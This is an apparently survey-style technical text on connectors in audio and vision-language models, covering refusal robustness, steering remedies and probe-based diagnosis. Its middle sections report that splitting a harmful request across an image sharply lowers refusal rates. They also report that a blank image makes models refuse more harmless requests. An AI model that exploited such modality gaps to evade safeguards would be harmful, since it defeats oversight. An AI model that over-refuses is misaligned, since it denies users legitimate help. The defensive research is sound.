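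Billa also trained simple classifiers to recover the spoken text from the vectors, which avoids that bias. In Ultravox, they recovered 3% of the characters at the first layer and 20% at the last. In Qwen2-Audio, they recovered 50% at the first layer. Sound can therefore become readable before the deep layers, and how early it does probably depends on the connector and its training. A researcher could test this in DeSTA2.5-Audio by applying a method like LatentLens to the 64 query outputs themselves.

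### Refusing spoken requests

Llama 3.1 refuses most harmful written requests. To test whether it still does so when the requests are spoken, Lu and colleagues used VoiceBench, in which a speech synthesizer reads written prompts aloud. The prompts include 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 98.27% of these, one more request than a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the same Llama answers the transcript (98.08%).

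In both systems on this test, Whisper transcribes the request and a frozen Llama processes the words as ordinary text. DeSTA2.5-Audio only adds 64 vectors in front of them. The result shows that these vectors don't stop Llama from refusing a harmful request that it also receives as text. It doesn't show whether Llama would refuse based on the query outputs alone, which one could test by removing the transcript. The score also doesn't penalize a system for refusing harmless requests.

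Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured a lower refusal rate for DeSTA2.5-Audio, 87%, on a different selection of spoken requests. They also altered the vectors inside the system and found that refusal depended strongly on the middle and later layers of Llama and hardly at all on the direction they tested in the Q-Former's output. This is consistent with the refusals coming from Llama's response to the words. They warn that when the recordings are text read word for word, a model may simply be reusing what it learned from text.

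A frozen language model can still refuse harmful spoken requests without receiving a transcript. In *AzeroS*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a speech system around a frozen Qwen2.5 that receives no transcript, and it refused 98.65% of the AdvBench requests. Qwen2.5 alone refused 99.04% when given the requests as text, and a pipeline that used transcripts refused 98.27%. AzeroS has a per-frame connector, so these results don't establish whether DeSTA2.5-Audio, which uses a Q-Former, would do the same without a transcript.

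Shao and colleagues also trained three small versions with the same frozen Qwen2.5, frozen encoder and speech, changing only the task the connector was trained on.

| Training task | AdvBench requests refused | VoiceBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the exact transcript when asked to transcribe | 3.46% | 22.26 |
| Reproduce Qwen's own reply to the transcript and a request to transcribe | 95.96% | 57.89 |
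| Reproduce Qwen's own reply to the transcript, with no instruction | 98.27% | 68.70 |

In the first version, Qwen refused only about 4% of these requests in speech, although with the same weights it refuses 99% of them in writing. It did not necessarily help with the other 96%, because a connector that has learned only transcription probably makes Qwen write down the request instead of responding to it, much as SALMONN did with its instructions. Still, a developer could not have relied on the frozen weights to preserve the refusals.

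The second version's result is more surprising because it was also trained on transcription. Qwen's own replies differ slightly from the bare transcript, sometimes adding a phrase or a follow-up question, and these differences were enough to restore most of the refusals. Shao and colleagues think this variation makes it harder for the connector to learn one rigid response.

All of these tests use requests whose words are harmful. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) also includes cases where the reason for caution is in the sound, such as who is speaking. When the benchmark's reference system received this information in writing, it responded safely to almost every item. The audio models did much worse on every type of cue, although they still refused most requests that were explicitly harmful. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, a transcript would not convey such cues, so the 64 query outputs would have to.

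### Successors in 2026

Several systems keep the self-generated targets but drop the transcript, and most of them also drop the query transformer. Besides AzeroS and the system by Zhou and colleagues, these systems include *ALARM* (Grinberg and Shahmohammadi, 2026), which connects four audio encoders to a frozen version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| System | Connector | Query transformer | Transcript |
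|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Q-Former with 64 outputs | Yes | If it detects speech |
| AzeroS | Two small networks, each converting four frames at a time | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | One small network of the same kind | No | No |
| ALARM-P | Per-frame outputs for Whisper, 20 learned queries for each of three other encoders | In part | No |
| ALARM-CA | Cross-attention with Whisper's frames as the queries | No | No |

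ALARM-CA uses cross-attention, but it isn't a query transformer in BLIP-2's sense, because its queries come from the recording and their number grows with the recording's length. The two versions of ALARM can be roughly compared on MMAU's full test, where ALARM-P scored higher on speech (66.7% against 61.1%) and ALARM-CA scored higher on environmental sounds (61.1% against 58.5%). Grinberg and Shahmohammadi explain that ALARM-P passes on Whisper's speech information intact but compresses the other encoders' information into a fixed number of vectors.

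The ALARM paper could copy the original Qwen3's scores on text benchmarks because nothing on the text-only path had changed. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose developers fine-tuned the language model, scored 47.0% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.3% for the Qwen2.5 model it was built from.

When a reasoning model generates its own training targets from a text description, its reasoning mentions the "metadata", and a system trained on these targets would talk about metadata when played a recording. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi therefore have the same frozen model rewrite its reasoning as if it had heard the sound. The rewritten targets are still in the model's own words, but they differ from what it would write in response to the description. The connector is thus deliberately trained to change the model's behaviour a little.

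AzeroS and the model by Zhou and colleagues are trained without instructions. The language model receives only the sound and has to reproduce what it would have written in response to a description of that sound. Shao and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "transcribe" trains the connector to discard everything the instruction doesn't need. Results from their three small versions support this, at least for speech.

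Zhou and colleagues go further, claiming that if a sound and its description lead to the same distribution of responses with no instruction, they will do so under every instruction. This doesn't follow. Suppose that, without an instruction, a language model replies to "the weather is great" in the same way whether the description gives the speaker's age as 20 or 70. A connector that discards the age would then lead to the same responses as the description, but it would fail if someone asked how old the speaker was.

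Shao and colleagues encountered this problem. When they told Qwen2.5 to reply like a concise conversation partner, its replies, which served as the training targets, left out details such as the speaker's age. They had to add an instruction asking for a full description to restore those details.

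## Whether refusals survive when a request arrives as an image

DeSTA2.5-Audio usually gives its frozen language model a transcript of a spoken request, so the model can refuse the request based on its text. Pictures seldom come with a transcript, so if part of a harmful request is in a picture, the language model receives that part only through the connector. It may then answer a request that it would have refused in writing. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

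### The same request in two forms

The experiment used 972 pairs of unsafe requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test collection. Each pair has a text-only version and a version in which an image supplies part of the meaning. For example, in one of the collection's harmless pairs, the image contains the phrase "inclusive economic growth in developing countries", and the text asks for strategies to reach the goal in the image. GPT-4o mini classified each response as a refusal or not.

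| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | −40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | −26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | −32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | −26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | −26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | −22.12 |

The average refusal rate for the four open models (the first four rows) fell from 57.5% to 25.9%. The paper gives this fall as 31.61%, but it is 31.61 percentage points, or 55% of the starting rate.

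Refusal rates fell for all six models, but the size of the fall is less certain. Zhang and colleagues later tested a remedy on 772 of the same image requests. Without the remedy, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% of them, or about 196, although it had refused only six of 972 in the first test. The rates for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama also differ by 12 to 13 points between the two tests, and the paper gives no reason. An answer that isn't a refusal can also be harmless. In the second test, a safety classifier judged 61% of LLaVA-1.5's responses harmless without the remedy.

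### Did the models understand the request?

Models might refuse less often simply because the picture makes the request vaguer. In the first of two checks on this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The models judged that they did for 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. However, the models were told that they would see only the text of the image version, so it's unclear how they could assess a meaning that is partly in the picture.

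For the second check, GPT-5.4-mini classified responses that weren't refusals. On average, 92% of them addressed the original request at least in part, ranging from 83% for LLaVA-1.5 to 98% for Qwen2.5-VL. These figures probably come from a small sample, because LLaVA-NeXT's percentages (25%, 68.75% and 6.25%) are exact multiples of 1/16, which would be impossible if all of its roughly 933 non-refusals had been classified.

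The second check makes it unlikely that the models mostly misread the pictures. But a model can understand a request without treating it as harmful, and neither check tests for that.

### Changed weights or image-derived vectors

The fall has two obvious explanations. The language models in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL received further training on image data, which may have weakened their refusals. Alternatively, the refusal behaviour may be intact, but vectors computed from an image may not activate it.

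Each model had the same weights in both halves of the test, so a general weakening of refusals would have made it refuse less in both and can't by itself explain the gap. But further training could have weakened refusals mainly for inputs with images, for instance by teaching the language model to answer any question that follows a picture. Only a system with a frozen language model rules this out.

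Among the four open models, only Llama 3.2 Vision meets that condition. Meta says it left the language model's weights unchanged while training the image encoder and the cross-attention layers that bring in image information. Llama's refusals still fell by 27 points, about as much as LLaVA-NeXT's, so refusals can fall this much without any change to the language model's weights.

This evidence is still indirect for systems like BLIP-2, because none of the four open models has a query transformer. Llama receives image information through added layers, as Flamingo does, and the other three results come from tuned language models. In work on speech models, Shao and colleagues isolated the connector's effect more cleanly by changing only its training task.

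The two versions of each request also differ in wording, which can change even a frozen language model's response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by keeping the text fixed. They gave ten models 472 harmful written requests, each with no image and with seven kinds of image. Five of the models refused over 90% of the requests in every condition.

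One of the other five was Qwen2.5-VL, which Zhang and colleagues had also tested. It refused 90.7% of the written requests without an image, 85.2% with a blank one, 90.9% with an unrelated harmless photograph and 76.9% with a harmful picture. The largest of these drops is 14 percentage points, compared with 32 when the picture carried part of the request. The two studies used different requests, but the comparison suggests that refusal rates fall much more when an image carries some of the request's meaning than when it only accompanies the text.

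Evidence from inside the models supports this. Li, Zhang and colleagues traced refusals of written requests to between 48 and 130 neurons per model, fewer than 0.01% of the total. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons, and those had no consistent effect on new pictures. The researchers examined only the language models, so the connectors' role remains unknown.

### Images that make models more cautious

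An image can also increase refusals. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests that sound risky, such as questions about privacy or self-harm, without changing the text.

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
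| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

On plainly neutral requests, refusals rose by at most two points in three of these four models. On the risky-sounding requests, refusals rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, but did not rise in three other open models. The blank image also lowered compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 18 points.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger blank image produces more visual tokens, and refusals rose from 73% with 64 tokens to 86% with 2,304. Filler text of the same length never raised refusals above 54%, the rate without an image. BLIP-2 always uses 32 visual tokens, so image size couldn't affect refusals in this way.

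*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures with written descriptions in longer conversations. In each dialogue, a user asks three questions about a photograph, with a harmful aim that either emerges gradually or is explicit from the start. Each dialogue also has a harmless counterpart and a text-only version that describes the relevant parts of the scene. GPT-5-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5, for safety awareness on the harmful dialogues and for helpfulness on the harmless ones. To score well on safety, a model must refuse or redirect once the aim is clear, but not before.

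Claude Opus 4.5 and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored higher on safety with the picture than with the description, both when the user stated the aim at the start and when it emerged gradually. LLaVA-7B scored slightly higher with the picture when the aim emerged gradually, but lower when the user stated it at the start. Claude's caution also made it clearly less helpful with pictures in the harmless versions of the dialogues with a stated aim.

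Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models use the image to respond more cautiously. That interpretation is based on only three models, and Llama's overall safety scores (2.49 and 2.27 for the two kinds of dialogue) were hardly better than LLaVA's (2.48 and 2.10). The smaller Llama's loss of refusals in the paired test doesn't contradict the result. In that test, a single short question depended on the picture for its meaning, whereas here the model also had a whole conversation as context.

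InstructBLIP is the only system in MTMCS-Bench that has a Q-Former and a frozen language model, Vicuna. Its safety scores were 2.27 and 1.39, and the second was the lowest of all 15 models. But it picked the user's aim from four options correctly only 22% to 23% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. It probably couldn't follow the dialogues well enough for us to learn much about Vicuna's refusals from its safety scores. The scores also combine the picture and text-only versions.

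MiniGPT-4 would allow a cleaner test, in which a researcher could give it the same written requests with no image, a blank image and an unrelated photograph. Any difference from the refusal rate without an image would have to come from the visual tokens.

### Measuring the shift

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in their paired test to a shift in the language model's internal vectors. They represented each input $x$ by the vector $e(x)$ at its last position in one layer. Using text-only inputs, they subtracted the average vector of harmless requests from the average vector of harmful requests that the model refused. They then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $d$.

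Next, they estimated how far along $d$ a vector must lie for the model to refuse. They pushed the vectors of 20 harmless inputs along $d$ and searched for the smallest push that turned each answer into a refusal. The median push is the boundary $\tau$, which they estimated separately for text and for image inputs. With $\mu$ as the average vector of harmless inputs, the position of an input is

$$s(x) = (e(x) - \mu) \cdot d, \qquad \text{refusal expected if } s(x) \ge \tau$$

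Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\mu = (1, 1)$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 4$ for both text and image inputs. If the text version of a request has the vector (4, 5), its position is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the model should refuse. If the image version has the vector (3, 2), its position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the model should answer.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the unsafe text versions lay past the boundary, but only 42.6% of the image versions did. The figures for Llama were 89.0% for text and 51.9% for images. In the two LLaVA models, they were about 32% for text and almost zero for images.

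To test whether the direction still controls refusals when an image is present, the researchers pushed the vectors of 50 harmless image requests per model by $\tau$ along $d$. The models then refused 68% to 92% of them. This is partly by definition, since $\tau$ is the push that was enough for about half of the original sample. The controls are more informative, with refusal rates of 0% to 8% for a push of the same size in the opposite direction and 0% to 18% for one at right angles.

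So the models can still refuse when an image is present. It is harder to establish why the unsafe image requests lie on the wrong side of the boundary. The image may have displaced the vector of a request that the model would otherwise treat as harmful, or the model may never have connected the picture with harm. Either would put the vector among the harmless ones. A single direction derived from text may also miss part of what happens with pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues captured text refusals with about five directions but needed at least 50 for harmful pictures.

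### Moving the vectors back

MMAligner, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, trains the model to move unsafe image requests past the boundary. With $\delta = s(x) - \tau$, the loss for such a request is

$$0.5 \log(1 + e^{-\delta}) + 0.05\, \max(0, \delta)^2$$

The first term is large when the vector falls short of the boundary, and the second grows if the vector moves far past it. In the invented example, the image version has $\delta = -2$ and a loss of 1.06. The loss is lowest at about $\delta = 1.2$, a little past the boundary. Other terms keep the vectors of harmless image requests close to their original positions. Training used 200 pairs and about six minutes of GPU time.

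The method uses LoRA, which modifies the language model, so it no longer guarantees that responses to text-only requests stay the same. The measured changes in refusal rates were modest. On written requests from AdvBench, LLaVA-NeXT's rate rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, and on another set, LLaVA-1.5's fell from 94.8% to 91.9%.

Zhang and colleagues compared MMAligner with retraining only the connector and with four *steering* methods, which change no weights but add a vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. The table gives averages over the four open models. MMBench is a test of ordinary questions about images.

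| Remedy | Unsafe image requests refused | Loss on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | – |
| Steering, four methods | 56% to 63% | 21% to 32% |
| Connector retrained | 70.8% | About 10% |
| MMAligner | 99.8% | About 1.1% |

MMAligner also caused few needless refusals. The models refused at most 3.3% of harmless image requests after training, compared with at most 1.7% before. However, the 99.8% was measured on data from the same collection as the training pairs. On SaLAD, a separate set of everyday situations, refusals rose from 23.8% to 75.0%.

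Retraining the connector nearly doubled the refusal rate here but made ordinary answers considerably worse. In a system like BLIP-2, this retraining would keep the text-only guarantee.

The table may be unfair to steering, because Zhang and colleagues built their own versions of the four methods. One of them is ShiftDC, which Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. It removes the part of the image's shift that affects the model's judgement of safety. Zou and colleagues tested it on MiniGPT-4, among other models, and found no such loss. MiniGPT-4's score went from 1,481.4 to 1,482.4 on one test of visual ability and from 20.4 to 20.5 on another. The layer and strength of the steering may account for much of the difference.

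Steering by a fixed vector has another limitation, because different requests call for different responses. A request for help with a crime calls for a refusal, whereas a question about an illness may call for advice to see a doctor. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, therefore compute a new steering vector for each input. During training, they append a desirable response to each request, then an undesirable one, and record the language model's vector at the last position each time. The difference $z$ is the steering vector for that request:

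$$z = h^{+} - h^{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(c)$$

In use, the two responses aren't available in advance, so a small network $g$ predicts $z$ from $c$, the vector at the last position of the request in a later layer. The system multiplies the prediction by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the vector $h$ of every token it generates. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, $g$ has only about 0.8 million weights. The vision-language model's own weights don't change.

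Parekh and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with image requests from MM-SafetyBench. The unsafe score is the share of responses that a classifier labels harmful, averaged over several thresholds, and quality is a rating from 0 to 9.

| Steering vector | Unsafe score | Refers user to an expert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
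| Fixed, for refusing | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Predicted for each input | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |

A random vector removed a third of the unsafe responses, so some of the improvement comes from disturbing the model. The fixed vector was nearly as good as the predicted one at preventing harmful answers. Predicting a vector for each input mainly helped by making the model recommend an expert more often.

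Quality fell by about 5% with the predicted vector, but the raters scored only responses to harmful or sensitive requests. The experiment therefore didn't measure how steering affects the quality of answers to ordinary questions about pictures. A developer could limit any loss of quality to inputs with an image by turning steering off for text-only inputs.

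## Finding which part caused an error

Different faults in BLIP-2 can produce the same benchmark score, and each needs a different repair. Suppose BLIP-2 answers questions about the colour of a ball, with four possible colours, and gets 55% right. The colour may reach the language model for only 40% of the pictures, because the encoder missed it or the Q-Former dropped it, and the model guesses on the rest (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55). Or the colour may reach the language model every time, but the model uses it for only 40% of the pictures and guesses on the rest. Or 55% of the balls in the test may be red, and the model may answer "red" whatever the picture shows.

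### When the likelier sentence wins

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* measures how far a model can get by preferring likely text. A model that writes captions also assigns a probability to any caption a researcher supplies. The researcher can therefore pair one picture with several captions and count how often the true one scores highest. For a picture $i$ and a caption $t$ of $m$ tokens, the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

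$$s(t, i) = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1},\, i)\Big)^{1/m}$$

A language model can score the same captions without a picture. The table gives results, in percent, for FlanT5 alone and for BLIP-2 built on FlanT5.

| Test | Wrong captions | Guessing | FlanT5, text only | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, Flickr30k captions | The true caption with its words shuffled | 20.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 |
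| ARO, relations | Two objects swapped | 50.0 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replacement | Plausible, with one detail changed | 50.0 | 51.4 | 82.4 |
| SugarCrepe, addition | Plausible, with one detail added | 50.0 | 40.9 | 76.2 |

BLIP-2's score of 99.7% is not evidence that it used the pictures, because FlanT5 can reject "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water" from the text alone. The SugarCrepe scores are better evidence, because a model given only the text does about as well as guessing on that benchmark.

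BLIP-2's visual tokens also act as a soft prompt for captions, which may change which text the language model scores as likely. The paper tested for this effect in BLIP, the earlier captioning model, by giving it images of random noise. BLIP still picked the true SugarCrepe caption 74.6% of the time on average. The paper reports no random-noise score for BLIP-2, so it is unclear how much of BLIP-2's 78.4% average on SugarCrepe depends on the picture.

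### Dividing out the language prior

The probability of a text before the picture is taken into account, $P(t)$, is called the *language prior*. Suppose a caption's frequency differs between training and test, but kitchens and ducks look the same in both. By Bayes' rule, the right score for the test is then

$$P_{\text{test}}(t \mid i) \;\propto\; P(i \mid t)\, P_{\text{test}}(t) \;\propto\; P(t \mid i)\, \frac{P_{\text{test}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

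If all the captions in the test are equally common, this means dividing by $P(t)$. If they are as unevenly distributed as in training, no correction is necessary. The paper covers the cases in between with a power $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{P(t \mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

To estimate $P(t)$, one can average the caption's score over many pictures or over a few images of random noise.

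One of the paper's examples is a picture of people posing in a kitchen, wrongly captioned as people cooking. The probabilities here are invented.

| Caption | $P(t \mid i)$ | $P(t)$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are posing in a kitchen (true) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.224 | 5 |
| People are cooking in a kitchen | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.155 | 2 |

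Without the correction, the wrong caption scores higher, even though the picture made the true caption five times as probable and the wrong one only twice as probable. Information about the posing must have passed through the encoder and the connector and affected the language model's output, where the prior outweighed it. If the two ratios had been equal, the developer would have had to look for the fault at an earlier stage.

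The correction can also reduce accuracy. A shuffled caption's probability might rise tenfold, from 0.000000001 to 0.00000001, and so score higher than the true caption, whose probability rises only fivefold. With $\alpha = 1$, BLIP's accuracy on the shuffled Flickr30k captions fell from 99.5% to 44.5%. The power $\alpha$ therefore has to be tuned for each test.

| BLIP-2 model and test | No correction | $\alpha = 1$ | Tuned $\alpha$ |
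|---|---|---|---|
| With FlanT5, SugarCrepe average | 78.4 | – | 85.4 |
| Stage-one Q-Former, SugarCrepe average | 92.3 | – | 94.8 |
| With FlanT5, Winoground | 25.3 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| With FlanT5, EqBen | 8.5 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Winoground and EqBen both use pairs of pictures and captions, and a model scores only if it picks the right caption for both pictures. Guessing gives 25%, but a model that always picks the more likely caption gets zero, which explains how BLIP-2 could score 8.5%. Even after the correction, BLIP-2 did no better than guessing on EqBen, so the prior wasn't its only problem.

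The second row comes from the stage-one Q-Former, which writes captions without a language model. It uses the same frozen encoder as the FlanT5 version and scores 14 points higher. The encoder's vectors must therefore contain much of what the FlanT5 version gets wrong. Either the second stage made the Q-Former drop it, or FlanT5 doesn't use it. (Part of the 14 points may come from a prior that suits these captions better, but a gap of 9 points remains after the correction.)

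### The same recording as sound and as text

With speech, a researcher can replace the recording with a transcript and see whether the language model does better. In *ALAS*, Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four audio models on recordings and then on Whisper's transcripts of them, using the same instructions. Of the four, only SALMONN has a Q-Former. Audio Flamingo 3 has a per-frame connector.

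| Task | SALMONN, sound | SALMONN, transcript | Audio Flamingo 3, sound | Audio Flamingo 3, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emotions | 50% | 35% | 73% | 44% |
| Open questions about speech | 67% | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Multiple-choice questions about speech (MMAU) | 41% | 53% | 67% | 66% |

SALMONN scored 15 points higher on emotions with the sound than with a transcript. A transcript leaves out the tone of voice, so this suggests that SALMONN's Q-Former passes on something about the voice. On MMAU, SALMONN scored 12 points higher with the transcript, so its language model can answer some questions that it gets wrong from the sound. The fault lies either in the vectors that the language model receives or in how it uses them. Mousavi and colleagues didn't test the models on the questions alone, so their experiment doesn't show how many answers came from guessing.

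They also measured, layer by layer, how closely the language model's vectors for the sound match its vectors for the transcript. For each audio vector $i$, they compute the cosine similarity to every one of the $T$ transcript tokens, then rescale these similarities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives $z_{ij}$. Whisper's timestamps supply the token $c_i$ for the word spoken at that moment. The score for a layer, averaged over $n$ audio vectors, is

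$$\text{ALAS} = \frac{1}{n \ln T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln \frac{\exp(z_{i,c_i})}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_{ij})}$$

A lower score is better. With three tokens whose rescaled similarities are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the score is 0.29 if the first token is correct, 1.41 if the second is correct and 2.52 if the third is correct.

Mousavi and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean no information, but in this example a random choice averages 1.41. The rescaling always spreads the similarities out, so a token picked at random scores higher on average than it would if all the similarities were equal. For longer transcripts, the random average is roughly $1 + 0.5/\ln T$, or 1.11 for 100 tokens. SALMONN's scores at its best layers were 1.10 for emotions, 1.14 for open questions and 1.10 for MMAU, about what chance would give. The other models scored between 0.90 and 1.05.

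A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers compared the sound with a transcript of a different recording, the other models' scores got worse by 0.08 to 0.23, while SALMONN's changed by no more than 0.03. SALMONN's vectors must still carry the words, because it transcribes clean speech with only about 2% of the words wrong, so the researchers can't be right to conclude that the vectors carry no signal specific to the transcript. The score reflects words only if the vector for a sound points in a similar direction to the vector for the written word, and a Q-Former can pass words on in other directions. A poor alignment score therefore doesn't prove that the connector lost anything.

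### Probes on both sides of the connector

A more direct test is to train one probe on the encoder's vectors and another on the connector's outputs to predict the same fact. Unlike the neighbour comparison by Li, Tang and colleagues, this test can show which facts were lost.

The probe can be a query transformer. In *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026) attached a small module with four learned queries to the frozen encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. The module was trained to identify the camera's movements in one-second clips from a list of 15, such as "pan left" and "tilt up", and got the whole set right in 45.0% of clips. Most complete video models, given four options, did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

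The probe worked best on the output of the encoder's block 7 and got worse in later blocks, so the camera movements had become harder to read before the connector received anything. Feng and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents camera motion only weakly.

Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They trained a second query module on the same block of the same frozen encoder, first to imitate a network built for 3D geometry and then to name the movements. This module had fewer trainable weights and got 63.8% of clips right, so the vectors contained more information about the camera than the original probe could extract. A probe may fail because it was badly trained, so its failure is weak evidence that information is missing.

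Feng and colleagues placed no probe after the connector, but Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) did in *Response Wide Shut?*, for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and other models. They trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors, the connector's outputs and the language model's output vectors, averaging over positions each time. The accuracies are in percent.

| System and task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
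|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, counting one to four objects | 96.6 | 95.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP, counting one to four objects | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| BLIP-2, naming dog breeds | 93.6 | 92.0 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| InstructBLIP, naming dog breeds | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |

In both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the Q-Former kept nearly all the information the probes could find about the number of objects and the breed of the dog. BLIP-2 still counted no better than chance. Chandhok and colleagues attribute its weaker answers on the simpler test of naming objects to its lack of instruction tuning, which may also explain its poor counting. The versions they tested probably also use different language models (OPT and Vicuna), so comparing BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

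For spatial relations such as "left of", they found the reverse, with the written answers correct more often than the probes. Unless it guessed, the language model can only have got the positions from the connector's outputs, so the probes must have missed information that was there. Averaging the vectors is a likely reason, at least for encoders and connectors that keep one vector per patch, because it removes the order of the vectors.

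### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by using a feature that the rest of the model never uses. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has no query transformer. The model had to match a squiggle in one image to one of four in another. It chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe on the vector from which it produces its answer was correct 64% of the time. A gap of 21 points remained after adjusting for any preference among the four answer letters.

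Zhang then removed the signal the probe was reading, and in other runs made it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Pushing the vector at the same place towards a different answer letter changed a few percent of the answers, so the model did respond to other edits there. The probe could therefore read the correct match, but amplifying that signal didn't help the model answer.

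On the harder task of finding the same part on two different objects of one kind, the visual tokens contained the information, but little of it reached the position where the model answers. Training only a small set of attention heads that compare the images raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. So the same model can fail in two places, depending on the task, and a probe at a single position would have missed one of the failures.

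### Objects that aren't in the picture

Vision-language models sometimes report objects that are absent, an error called *object hallucination*. Li, Du and colleagues introduced the POPE benchmark in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They used 500 photographs with six questions each. Half of the questions were about objects that were present, and they chose the absent objects in three ways. The scores are from 2023, and the columns for false "yes" answers are calculated from the published figures.

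| Absent objects | MiniGPT-4, accuracy | MiniGPT-4, false "yes" | InstructBLIP, accuracy | InstructBLIP, false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.8% | 27.0% | 88.7% | 16.5% |
| Common in the dataset | 68.3% | 45.8% | 81.4% | 31.2% |
| Often seen with the objects present | 66.6% | 50.1% | 74.4% | 44.6% |

In every version of the test, InstructBLIP recognized about 93% of the objects that were present. Nearly all of the drop in its score came from reporting absent objects that one might expect in such a scene. This looks like a language prior, but the test can't identify which part of the model caused the errors, because a connector trained on captions could also produce similar outputs for dining rooms with and without a chair.

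An earlier experiment in the same paper does locate part of the problem. When the researchers asked MiniGPT-4 for "a short caption", 9.5% of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 31.5% when they asked for "a brief description". MiniGPT-4's Q-Former never receives the instruction, so the 32 visual tokens for each picture were the same both times. The increase must have arisen in the language model, which wrote captions nearly five times as long for the second prompt and so had more chances to add an invented object. The same reasoning wouldn't work for InstructBLIP, whose visual tokens depend on the instruction.

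Object hallucination was still a problem in 2026, and training could make it worse. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* reports that fine-tuning a model on descriptions of objects in pictures with the usual next-token loss lowered its accuracy on POPE. Fine-tuning on the same data with an additional loss that linked image patches to words raised its accuracy.

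*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) adds a baseline to a set of tests that includes POPE, by replacing the visual tokens with random noise. This is useful because a model could beat the 50% expected from coin-flip guessing without seeing the image, at least on the version of POPE that picks absent objects at random. It could do so by answering "yes" for common objects such as people and "no" for rare ones.

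### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer tests a system like BLIP-2 on photographs of dogs with balls. Each question has four equally common answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. For the third test, the developer removes the image and gives the language model a caption that states the relevant fact. The scores are invented.

| Question | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Caption instead of image | Full system |
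|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the ball? | 96% | 93% | 97% | 58% |
| Which corner is the ball in? | 94% | 41% | 98% | 38% |
| Which brand name is on the ball? | 29% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| Which country does this breed come from? | 95% | 92% | 54% | 51% |

The system gets the colour wrong on 42 pictures in 100, while the connector probe gets it wrong on only 7, so the colour was readable in the query outputs for at least 35 of the 42. The language model can also answer when the caption states the colour. The fault is therefore in how the colour is passed from the connector to the language model. Since the language model is frozen, the developer would retrain the connector, even though it hasn't lost the colour. Before retraining, it would be worth running the system on noise images. If it nearly always answers "red", dividing by the prior may fix many of the errors without any training.

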